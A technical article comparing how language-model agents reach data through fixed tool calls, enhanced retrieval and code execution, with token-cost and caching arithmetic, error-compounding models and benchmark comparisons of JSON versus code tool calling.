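# Fixed Tool Calls, Enhanced Retrieval and Code Execution: How Much Freedom to Give a Language Model Over Its Tools

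## Three ways to connect a language model to outside data

By itself, a large language model can use only what it learned in training and the text of the current conversation. It cannot look up yesterday's sales or read an employee's hotel bills unless other software fetches them. Developers can connect the model to such data in three ways. They can give it prewritten functions to call, search a collection of documents and show it the most relevant passages, or let it write a program and show it the program's output.

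These arrangements differ mainly in who decides where to look, what to ask for and what to do with the answer. A developer can make those choices beforehand or leave them to the model. *Agency* here means only the share of these choices left to the model. It implies nothing about whether the model has intentions or an inner life.

### The loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent for engineers as a language model plus a *harness*, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the current state. The model and harness work in a loop.

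1. The harness sends the model a text with the user's question, descriptions of the available actions, and a record of everything so far.
2. The model writes either an answer for the user or a request for an action, in an agreed format.
3. If it wrote a request, the harness carries out the action and appends the result to the text.
4. The harness sends the longer text back, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer or the harness reaches a limit on turns or tokens.

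The model writes requests, and code in the harness acts on them, so the model never runs anything itself. The loop behind an "agent" is simple enough that Navid (2025) writes it out in a few dozen lines of Python in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, a tutorial for developers who use the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic.

The growing text must fit in the model's *context window*, whose size is measured in tokens (words and fragments of words). Anything added to the window takes up room, and the model processes it again on every later turn, which causes much of the expense of tool use.

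A question from office life makes the differences concrete. Which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter? The example comes from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post of November 2025. Three functions are available. `get_team_members` lists a department's staff and their seniority levels, `get_expenses` returns one person's expense items for one quarter, and `get_budget_by_level` gives the limits for a level. Each person has 50 to 100 items, so the answer lies scattered over 1,000 to 2,000 lines. (Anthropic puts it at more than 2,000, slightly beyond what its own numbers allow.)

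### Fixed tool calls

For a fixed call, the developer writes the function and a description of it. A description of the expense function might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_expenses",
  "description": "List one employee's expense items for a quarter.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "user_id": {"type": "string"},
      "quarter": {"enum": ["Q1", "Q2", "Q3", "Q4"]}
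    },
    "required": ["user_id", "quarter"]
  }
}
```

The harness places this in the context window next to the question. To get the data, the model writes a short message in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values, with the function's name and the arguments `{"user_id": "emp_07", "quarter": "Q3"}`. The harness can then check the message against the description to confirm that the function exists, both fields are present, and the quarter is one of the four permitted values. If the message passes, the developer's code runs and the harness adds the result to the conversation. If not, the harness can return an error and the model can try again.

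This check covers only the form of a request, so a request for the wrong employee still passes. Anthropic gives the example of a schema that describes a due date only as a string, which leaves the model to guess which date format to use. Anthropic also says the most common failures are choosing the wrong function and supplying the wrong arguments.

On the travel question, the model requests the team list, then 20 expense reports, then the budget limits. Every line of every report enters the context window, because the developer who wrote `get_expenses` fixed its output in advance. The model then has to add up each person's items in running text and compare the totals with the limits. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, counts 20 separate round trips to the model for such a job. That slightly overstates the number, since a model can put several requests in one message.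 In Navid's version, which has eight employees, it requested all eight reports at once. Even then, the model still has to read every report and add up the items.

Fixed calls can handle this question well if a developer foresees it and writes a function such as `get_over_budget(department, quarter)`, which would do the sums in ordinary code and return three names. The difficulty is with questions nobody foresaw, such as the same comparison restricted to people who changed departments in August.

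A *scripted pipeline* gives the model even less agency, because the model does not choose any of the steps. For example, a company might run a script at the end of each quarter that fetches the reports, totals them, and gives the model the names of the overspenders with an instruction to draft a polite email to each. The developer has made every decision about the data in advance.

Developers used to write custom code to connect each agent to each data source. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, replaces that code with a common set of messages. A server provides functions for using a data source, such as a database or a calendar. According to the MCP draft specification, the agent's client software sends `tools/list` to get the list of functions and `tools/call` to use one, and the list may vary with the requester's permissions. Model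 Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives each function a unique name and a schema, and describes the design as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call functions on its own.

MCP specifies how functions reach the harness, but not how the model uses them. In a post of 4 November 2025, Anthropic, which created MCP, proposed presenting MCP functions as a folder of code files that the model can browse and then call from programs it writes.

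### Enhanced retrieval

For retrieval, software splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, and builds an index of them before anyone asks a question. Some indexes record where each word occurs, so that a scoring formula, usually BM25, can favor passages that share the query's rarer words. Others store an *embedding* for each passage, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

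Enhanced retrieval adds query rewriting, filtering and reranking to the basic scheme known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system turns the user's question into a query, sometimes after expanding abbreviations or breaking the question into parts. The index returns perhaps a hundred candidate passages. Filters remove those that fail a hard condition, such as passages from the wrong year or from documents the user isn't allowed to see. A *reranker*, usually a slower model that reads the query and passage together, then reorders the rest by relevance. The top ten or so go into the context window, and the language model writes its answer from them.

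In this form the model makes none of the decisions about searching. If it writes the queries itself, reads the results and decides whether to search again, it is doing *model-steered search*, which much of the literature calls agentic RAG. Search is then one more function in the loop. Other methods use retrieval too. For example, Anthropic offers a search over function descriptions, so that an agent with hundreds of functions does not have to keep every description in its context window.

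Retrieval is the wrong method for the travel question because the answer depends on a total. Suppose the company has indexed every expense item as a small document. A query about third-quarter travel overspending returns the items most similar to it, probably some large airfares. But finding overspending requires adding up all the relevant expenses, including an $18 taxi receipt, even if it barely resembles the query.

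A person's travel spending is the sum of all her travel items, and the retrieved items may be only some of them. If no amount is negative, the sum of the retrieved items cannot exceed the true total. So if that sum is over the limit, she is over budget, but if it is under the limit, she could still be over budget. Refunds are negative amounts, so when there are refunds, even a sum over the limit doesn't prove that she is over budget. A better reranker doesn't help, because if 80 items count and the cutoff is 50, even a perfect ordering drops 30 of them. Raising the cutoff works only if somebody knows how many items there are to find, and relevance scores don't provide that number.

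Retrieval would work if it used an exact filter with no cutoff, returning every item where the employee is number 7, the quarter is Q3 and the category is travel. But that is a database query, and the ranking contributes nothing. Retrieval would also work if the finance department had already published a summary with everyone's totals, since the adding would already be done. It is well suited to one part of the problem, finding out whether company policy counts hotels and meals as travel, because the answer is probably in a single paragraph of one document.

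### Code execution

In *programmatic code execution*, the model writes a program that fetches and processes the data, and reads only what the program prints. The harness or the model provider's servers turn the function descriptions into *stubs*, which the program can call by name and which pass each call to the real function. For a database, an open connection can replace the stubs. The program runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it.

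Anthropic runs the model's Python program in a container. When the program reaches a call such as `get_expenses`, it pauses while the developer's application runs the real function on its own machines and sends back the result. The program then resumes, and the result stays out of the model's context window. When the program finishes, the model receives the printed output and either answers or writes another program. The outer loop is the same as before, but one of its steps now contains a smaller loop of tool calls.

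A program for the travel question, adapted from Anthropic's, needs only a few lines:

```python
team = await get_team_members("engineering")
for person in team:
    items = await get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(i["amount"] for i in items
                if i["category"] == "travel")
    budget = await get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    if spent > budget["travel_limit"]:
        print(person["name"], spent, budget["travel_limit"])
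```

It reads all 1,000 to 2,000 items, and the model reads two or three lines.

A model writing such a program needs to know the structure of the data in advance. When it reads an expense report directly, it can see which field holds the amount, but if it guesses the field's name wrong in a program, the program crashes and the model has to rewrite it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide to the same technique using JavaScript instead of Python, therefore recommends a schema for each function's output as well as its arguments. If the structure of a function's output isn't known in advance, OpenAI advises limiting the function to direct calls, where the model can inspect the result.

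A program also adds up exactly what its author selected, even if the selection is wrong. The script that Anthropic published lacks the `category` condition in the version above. It compares the sum of all expense items with the travel limit, although the company's description of the data includes meals. Meals on a trip may count toward that limit, depending on the policy. But a model that receives only the final names has no line items that could prompt it to check.

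A model that reads the data itself can also miss items. Navid ran the eight-person version against a mock expense service twice, once with direct tool calls and once with a program. (The tutorial labels the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a time stamp in the output dates from November 2025.) Both runs identified the same three people as over their limits, and for two of them the totals match to the cent. For the third, Alice Chen, the direct run gives $6,753.62 and the program gives $9,177.88. The model added the ten amounts it listed for her correctly, but it apparently overlooked items worth $2,424.26. This assumes that the service returned the same records both times, as the matching totals suggest. Navid does not mention the discrepancy. The direct run still reached the right answer about Chen because both totals exceed her $5,000 limit. If she had had a custom limit of $8,000, which the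 exercise allows, the direct run would have wrongly cleared her. One pair of runs cannot show how often such errors occur.

Programs differ widely in what they can access. In *programmatic tool calling*, the narrower form, a program can reach data only through functions the developer supplied. OpenAI runs each program in a fresh JavaScript engine without direct network access, package installation or a general file system. In *free code*, the wider form, the model may write any query, script or shell command that its environment permits. *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode*, Anthropic's documentation of an experimental feature in the programming assistant Claude Code, gives an example in which JavaScript searches a project with a shell command, edits the file it finds and runs the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that running such code safely requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring,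 overhead that direct calls avoid.

The border between the forms is blurrier than the names suggest. To illustrate programmatic tool calling, Anthropic's documentation uses a function named `query_database`, whose single argument is a string of SQL, the standard language for database queries. From the outside this is a fixed function. The string, however, is a small program, and a model could fill it with this:

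```sql
SELECT p.name, SUM(x.amount) AS spent, b.travel_limit
FROM staff p
JOIN expenses x ON x.staff_id = p.id
JOIN budgets b ON b.level = p.level
WHERE p.department = 'engineering'
  AND x.quarter = 'Q3' AND x.category = 'travel'
GROUP BY p.id, p.name, b.travel_limit
HAVING SUM(x.amount) > b.travel_limit;
```

That answers the travel question in one direct call, without any Python. A system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its arguments can express, rather than on how the call is packaged.

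### Who decides what

Seven decisions come up whenever a system fetches data for a model. The table shows who makes each of them in the typical case.

| Decision | Scripted pipeline | Fixed tool calls | Enhanced retrieval | Programmatic tool calling | Free code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which source | Developer | Model, among the functions supplied | Developer, who built the index | Model, among the functions supplied | Model, within what the environment can reach |
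| Which operation | Developer | Model, by picking a function | Developer | Model, with functions plus its own computation | Model |
| Which arguments | Developer's rules | Model | Search system, from the user's question | Model, through its program | Model |
| What order | Developer | Model, one turn at a time | Developer | Model, written ahead in the program | Model |
| How results are combined | Developer | Model, by reading them | Search system ranks, model reads | Model, through its program | Model, through its program |
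| What the model reads | Developer | Developer: whatever the function returns | Search system: the top passages | Model: what the program prints | Model: what the program prints |
| When to stop | Developer | Model | Developer | Model | Model |

If the model steered the search, the retrieval column would change in the rows for arguments, order and stopping, because the model would decide all three. The search system would still rank the results.

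The row on what the model reads shows a limit of fixed calls. An agent with fixed calls chooses which functions to call, with what arguments and in what order, but it cannot control how much text each call returns. Code execution lets the model choose how much to read, which explains both the savings and the blind spot about meals.

Developers still decide which functions exist, and the harness can stop any run. On both Anthropic's and OpenAI's platforms, developers can also set whether the model may call each function directly, only from a program, or either way. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval, so that it stays clear who authorised what. The same agent can therefore have wide freedom to read expense reports but almost no freedom to pay them.

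### What "more agency" runs together

People who say that an agent that can run code has "more agency" than one with fixed tool calls may mean any of several things, which can vary independently.

They may mean that code execution gives an agent new capabilities. An agent with a shell can open files and databases that no supplied function covers. But a developer can also add capabilities without letting the agent run code, for example by supplying a fixed function that sends email. And programmatic tool calling over the three expense functions doesn't give the model access to any new data.

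More freedom can also mean a freer form of expression. The program for the travel budget uses the same three functions as the direct calls, but adds a loop, variables and a condition, so that one program covers 20 people. This change of form also adds a small capability, because Python can sum a column and JSON can't.

Freedom may also mean control over the order of steps. An agent limited to plain JSON calls has a lot of this control, since it can look up one person, see something odd and change course. A scripted pipeline that asks a model to write one SQL query at step three gives the model none, even though SQL is very expressive. A program commits the model to an order before any results are in, and its branches can react to a result only in ways the model planned for when writing it. An agent that writes one long program may therefore have less opportunity to change course than one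 that makes 20 small requests. In Anthropic's description of Claude Code, the assistant without Code Mode reads each result before deciding on the next step. OpenAI recommends direct calls for searches in which each result should shape the next step, and programs for stages whose course is predictable.

An agent limited to three JSON functions and an agent with a shell differ in how they express their actions, which functions they can use, whether they can run calculations, and how often they can look at their results. Any of these differences could explain a gap in their scores. To test the form of expression alone, an experimenter would have to give both agents the same functions, give the JSON agent a calculator, and let both look at their results as often as they like.

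## What follows from the mechanics alone

Arithmetic explains part of the difference in cost and accuracy between an agent that makes one call at a time and an agent that writes programs. Cost depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and how often it rereads them. Accuracy depends on how many chances for error a run contains, and on whether anything reveals an error when it happens. A few lines of algebra give rough estimates of both, and so a rough prediction of what experiments should find.

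### Counting tokens

Let B be the tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and m the tokens of one call plus its result. If an agent makes n calls one after another, the model first reads B, then B + m, then B + 2m, and so on until it has all n results and can answer. Those n + 1 readings add up to

(n + 1)B + m·n(n + 1)/2

If the model instead puts all n calls in one message, it first reads B tokens and then B + nm, for a total of 2B + nm. If it writes a program of p tokens that prints s tokens, it also reads twice, and the total is 2B + p + s. The number and size of the tool results don't affect this total, because the results stay in the sandbox.

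Take 20 calls, with B = 5,000, m = 1,000, p = 500 and s = 200.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Longest single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 calls, one at a time | 315,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 calls in one message | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| One program | 10,700 | 5,700 |

Most of this saving comes from batching. Putting the calls in one message saves 285,000 tokens, about 94 percent of the saving, and replacing them with a program saves another 19,300. Batching divides the total number of tokens by (n + 1)/2, whatever B and m are. If an experiment compares a program only with one-at-a-time calls, most of the saving attributed to code could therefore have been achieved by batching plain JSON calls.

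In *ReWOO* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues derived a similar pair of formulas and built an agent that writes its whole plan before it calls any tool. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, this agent used 1,986 tokens per question, while ReAct, the standard method of alternating reasoning and calls, used 9,795. Both ran on GPT-3.5 and had similar accuracy. The gap is wider than the factor of 2.5 that batching gives for five readings, mainly because ReAct sent its worked examples again at every step, and those examples contained long search results. Batching also saves time. In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023), OpenAI's parallel calls were 1.61 and 2.76 times as fast as ReAct on two benchmarks, and a planner that scheduled the calls was up to 35 percent faster still.

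When results are long, a program uses far fewer tokens than a batch of calls. At 3,000 tokens per result, which is closer to a real expense report, the batch uses 70,000 tokens and the program still uses 10,700. Batching also doesn't shorten the longest prompt, so it fails once the results together exceed the context window. And a model can only batch requests that it can write before seeing any results. If each call needs an ID from the previous one, the model must either make the calls one at a time, which uses 315,000 tokens, or write a program, which uses 10,700. ReWOO avoids this limit in simple cases by letting the plan refer to earlier results with placeholders. A program loses its advantage if it prints everything it fetched.

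The formulas leave out the tokens that the model writes, which cost five times as much as input tokens on Anthropic's *Pricing* page. This omission usually matters little, since 20 short calls may be as long as one program, but it matters when the model has to carry data from one tool to another. In Anthropic's example, an agent downloads a meeting transcript and attaches it to a sales record. With direct calls, the model has to read the transcript and write it out again as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, whereas a program can pass the transcript in a variable.

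The same post describes a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this reduction comes from shrinking B, because the agent reads only the tool descriptions it needs. An agent with direct calls could do the same by searching the descriptions.

The same formulas apply to search. If the search is prepared in advance, the model reads B plus the passages once, which comes to 8,000 tokens if the passages take up 3,000. A model that directs its own search and searches five times, getting 3,000 tokens back each time, reads 75,000 tokens in total.

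### What caching changes

Prompt caching makes repeated reading much cheaper. The provider stores the state it computed for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 1.25 times the normal input price to write a token into their short-lived caches. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most current models, 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.2.

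In the 20-call run, only 25,000 of the 315,000 tokens are new, and the other 290,000 are repeats. The next table gives each arrangement's cost, counted in ordinary input tokens, assuming the provider writes every new token to the cache and reads every repeated one from it.

| Arrangement | No caching | Reads at 0.1 | Reads at 0.05 | Reads at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 315,000 | 60,250 | 45,750 | 38,500 |
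| One message | 30,000 | 31,750 | 31,500 | 31,375 |
| One program | 10,700 | 7,625 | 7,375 | 7,250 |

One-at-a-time calls now cost five to eight times as much as the program, down from 29 times. Batching's share of the saving falls from 94 percent to 54 percent at a read price of 0.1, and to 23 percent at 0.025, because batching mainly avoids rereading, which caching has already made cheap. A program also avoids reading the results for the first time, which caching does not discount. Batching still accounts for most of the tokens saved, but on the newest models it no longer accounts for most of the money saved.

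Real agents often miss the discount. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching defects in ten popular open-source agent systems and found that 108 raised no error. In their opening example, PrivateGPT put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the start of its instructions, so no two prompts began alike and the cache never matched. Another agent deleted old images from the conversation to save space, which invalidated the stored prefix.

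When caching works, it saves nearly as much as the arithmetic predicts. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-research agents with 10,000-token instructions. Caching cut costs by 79 to 81 percent on GPT-5.2 and by about 78 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 81 percent for the table's one-at-a-time run at a read price of 0.1. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut costs by 28 to 41 percent. Caching shortened the wait for the first token by at most 31 percent for any model, and a one-at-a-time agent still waits for 21 responses in a row. Caching also doesn't free any room in the context window.

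### How errors add up

Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if every step succeeds. The run then succeeds with probability qⁿ. A run of 20 steps at 99 percent each succeeds about 82 percent of the time, and a run of 50 steps at 98 percent each succeeds about 36 percent of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the formula and an upper bound of e^(−εn), where ε is the error rate 1 − q. The bound is nearly exact for small error rates, so halving the error rate allows about twice as many steps for the same chance of success.

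In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success drops to one half. At 99 percent success per step the answer is 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 693. They then tested the assumption that q stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps.

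Accuracy per step fell partly because the context got longer and partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Only the longer context makes qⁿ overestimate the chance of a run without mistakes, because in such a run the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate. Imitation matters once an agent has made a mistake and needs to recover. Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before answering mostly did not imitate their mistakes, and that GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in one turn. A Python loop adds up any number of items without such errors.

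In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. An agent that notices an implausible total can go back and check it, and some errors don't affect the answer. Also, n doesn't always grow with the size of the job. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. In software engineering, the score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, perhaps because longer document jobs don't need many more tool calls.

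A program replaces many chances of a small error with one chance of a large one. Suppose an agent reads expense reports through direct calls and judges each of 20 employees correctly 99 percent of the time, while a program is entirely right 95 percent of the time and otherwise has a bad filter that makes every row wrong. The program would score better if the list were graded as a whole, since it gets the full list right with probability 0.95 against 0.82, but worse if each row were graded separately, since it averages 1 wrong row against 0.2. The program's errors are easier to find, because checking any one employee by hand exposes the bad filter, while the same check finds a single slip among 20 only one time in 20.

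### Visible and silent errors

Another advantage of programs is that some of their errors are visible. When a program crashes over a wrong field name, the model can try again, but a filter that selects the wrong quarter raises no error.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let a program be right on the first try with probability a = 0.85, and let a share v = 0.6 of faulty programs raise a visible error. The model gets one retry after a visible error, and the retry also succeeds with probability 0.85. The chance of a right answer is then

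0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.93

First attempts that ran without errors but were wrong make up 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. The remaining 0.01 or so is failed retries, some of which also ran without errors.

Further retries would add almost nothing. With unlimited retries, every run ends in a program that runs cleanly, and 93.4 percent of those programs (0.85/0.91) are right. Making more of the faults visible would help much more. If v were 0.9, one retry would raise the success rate to 0.96, and silent first-try errors would fall to 0.015. A developer can raise v by having the program check its results, for example by stopping if the number of employees in its output differs from the number on the team list.

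The model assumes that retries are independent, which is often false. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports on coding agents that attempted each of 50 tasks five times. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted work all five times without ever solving the problem, and those runs made up 68 percent of its failures. A language model that wrongly counts meals as travel will probably do so again on a retry.

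The value of v also depends on the job. A database query with a wrong condition usually runs without an error. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, found that models consistently made fewer execution errors when they could correct their queries. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6's best row-matching score on medium-difficulty questions was 44 percent.

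Having a model review its own program for silent errors can do more harm than good. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, translate problems into formal specifications for a solver. When the models reviewed their own specifications, they broke 11.8 percent of the correct ones. At that rate, a review in the example above would break 0.10 of all first attempts. Silent errors make up only 0.06, so the review would do net harm even if it repaired all of them. Vaccarino and colleagues lowered the breakage rate to 1.3 percent by using fixed checks and accepting a rewrite only if it reduced the number of faults the checks found. At that rate, a review does more good than harm if it repairs about a fifth of the silent errors. These rates may differ for data-fetching programs,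 though.

Retries also use tokens. With a 300-token error message, one failed attempt raises the program's total from 10,700 to 17,300 before caching, and three failures in a row raise it above the batch's total. Retrying is harmless when the program only reads expense reports, but a program that crashes after sending seven of 20 emails may send those seven again.

Direct calls have silent errors too, like the $2,424.26 that went missing from Alice Chen's expenses.

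### Deciding before seeing

A model that commits to a program before seeing any results can fail if it forgets a case. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) traced some failures of code-writing agents to a missing branch. An agent that calls tools directly may recover from this mistake as it works.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a household task in a text-based simulation, where the agent has to find a vase and put it in a safe. The vase could be in any of 27 places, including the safe. An agent that looks as it goes can stop at the first vase, but a plan written in advance has to list every place. Code handles this better than ReWOO's plans, because a loop can stop when it finds a vase. Not knowing what a search will find therefore isn't much of a problem for a program if the model can write the test in advance. The model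 can do that when the test is whether a drawer contains a vase, but to test whether a complaint is serious enough to investigate, the program itself would have to call a language model to read each complaint.

Xu and colleagues also labeled 100 failures of each method on HotpotQA, allowing more than one label per failure. Poor reasoning appeared in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct ran out of context in 18 of its failures, while none of ReWOO's had this problem. The tools returned nothing useful in 29 of ReWOO's failures and 20 of ReAct's. For example, a ReWOO plan would look up a person and extract their age from an article that turned out not to give it. Seeing each result didn't always help ReAct, which sometimes alternated between two failing tools until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

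Writing code doesn't require doing everything in one program. If the model writes g programs and reads the output of each before writing the next, the first formula applies again, with p + s in place of m:

(g + 1)B + (p + s)·g(g + 1)/2

With four programs this comes to 32,000 tokens, slightly more than the batch of direct calls. If cache reads are billed at 0.1 times the normal input price, it costs the equivalent of 12,170 tokens, against 31,750 for the batch. An agent with working caching can therefore stop to inspect intermediate results several times and still cost less than the batch, though this is only worthwhile if it prints enough to inspect.

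### Predictions

The arithmetic leads to predictions that experiments can test.

1. On long chains of mechanical steps, code should be cheaper and more accurate than direct calls, and its lead should grow with the length of the chain.
2. On wide fan-out, where the same call goes to many people or files, code should beat one-at-a-time calls by a large factor. Its lead over parallel calls should be smaller and should depend on how long the results are.
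3. On sums, counts and exact copying, code should be more accurate even if both agents make the same calls. A calculator for the agent with direct calls should close part of that gap.
4. Where each step needs judgement about what the last one returned, a single long program should lose. Several short programs should lose less.
5. On tasks with one or two calls there should be little difference. For a single call, code saves tokens only if the program and its output are shorter than the call and its result.
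6. Code's mistakes should come in clusters, with whole answers wrong at once, so its advantage should look larger under all-or-nothing scoring than under row-by-row scoring.

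## Controlled experiments: the same functions called by JSON or by code

The best way to test these predictions is to give a model the same functions and tasks twice, having it call the functions with JSON in one run and with code in the other. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2024. Models usually do better with code, but the advantage ranges from zero to more than 50 points. Its size seems to depend largely on how many calls a task needs and how well the model writes programs.

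### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a design in which an agent writes all its actions as Python. An interpreter runs each piece of code and returns the output or error message. The model can then fix the code or write more.

Wang and colleagues first tested single calls, where loops and variables don't help, and the results were mixed. GPT-4 Turbo made the correct call 76.7 percent of the time in Python and 82.7 percent in JSON, while Llama-2-70B managed 35.6 percent in Python and 14.3 percent in JSON. The researchers suspected that companies had trained their closed models specifically to write JSON calls.

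The paper also introduces M3ToolEval, a set of 82 harder tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance that typically need several tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4 percent of them with code, 53.7 percent with calls in a plain-text format and 52.4 percent with JSON. The paper's claim of "up to 20% higher success rate" comes from code's 20.7-point lead over the second-best format. An older GPT-3.5 model gained more from switching from JSON to code, rising from 26.8 percent to 51.2 percent. The average gap across all 17 models was smaller, with 22.5 percent for code and 17.4 percent for JSON. The eight open models solved almost nothing in either format, and Claude Instant did worse with code, at 20.7 percent against 31.7 percent with JSON.

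The rules somewhat favored code. Each run ended after ten turns, and a JSON agent needed a separate action for each input, so it could run out of turns on work that code could finish in one turn with a loop. The code agent could also do arithmetic in Python. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the calling format from the effects of the ability to calculate and the number of steps available.

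*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven newer models on M3ToolEval, using code only and allowing one program per task. The models solved 46 to 74 percent of the tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only equaled GPT-4 Turbo's earlier score, but GPT-4 Turbo had up to ten turns and could continue after a wrong answer. When the newer models could run their code and revise it after errors, their average rose from 62 to 74 percent. Most of the failures raised no error. For example, a program might pass a hotel-booking function an argument that made no sense there, and the function would accept it.

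### Fourteen models on one benchmark

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) reports a broader comparison. It tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each entry has a user's request, function descriptions and a list of required calls. A model gets an entry right if it makes every required call with the right arguments. A script checks this by comparing text, which avoids using a language model as judge, a method that a recent audit of BFCL faulted.

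In the JSON condition, the model made ordinary tool calls. In the code condition, the prompt contained a Python module with a typed stub for each function, and the model wrote one script that imported the module and called the functions. The harness ran the script and then stopped, so both conditions used the same number of model calls in the main test. A script that crashed scored zero. This design keeps the comparison even but removes one of code's usual advantages, the chance to retry after a visible error.

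The table gives the percentage of correct entries in the main test and in two smaller tests described below.

| Model | Main test, JSON | Main test, code | Chains, JSON | Chains, code | 128 functions, JSON | 128 functions, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 | 87.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
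| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
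| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Mean of all 14 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 78.1 |
| Mean without GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 78.0 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

In the main test, ten models did better with code than with JSON, one did equally well with both, and three did worse with code. Patel and colleagues report this as code matching or exceeding JSON in 11 of 14 models. JSON still had a slightly higher mean score, 78.6 percent to 77.0, because the three models that did worse with code scored 20 to 27 points lower with it.

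The three models that did worse with code, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, all made the same mistake. They wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a real line break, despite instructions in the prompt not to, and Python rejected the script. Without these models, the means are 78.0 percent for JSON and 82.3 percent for code, a modest gain of 4.3 points. This is the better estimate of how much code helps a model that can format a script. The count of ten wins to three losses isn't overwhelming evidence for code either, since a split at least that lopsided would happen about 9 percent of the time if each model were equally likely to do better with JSON or with code.

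Code did worst on requests that need several independent calls. In BFCL's two parallel categories of curated requests, it averaged 71.4 percent against 85.5 for JSON. The line breaks could explain nearly all of this gap. Counting each model's attempt at an entry separately, JSON led by about 220 entries across all the parallel categories, and the three faulty models lost about 219 entries overall by switching to code. Patel and colleagues say only that the gap narrows without those three models. Code did best in *live_multiple*, a category of real users' requests, with 83.0 percent against 73.1 for JSON.

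### Chains of calls

Patel and colleagues tested chaining on 52 entries with 2 to 20 calls each, where later calls depend on earlier ones. Six models scored higher with code than with JSON, seven scored lower, and one tied. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1 percent with JSON to 40.4 percent with code, again because of line breaks. Excluding GPT-4.1, the mean scores are 87.1 percent for JSON and 88.8 percent for code.

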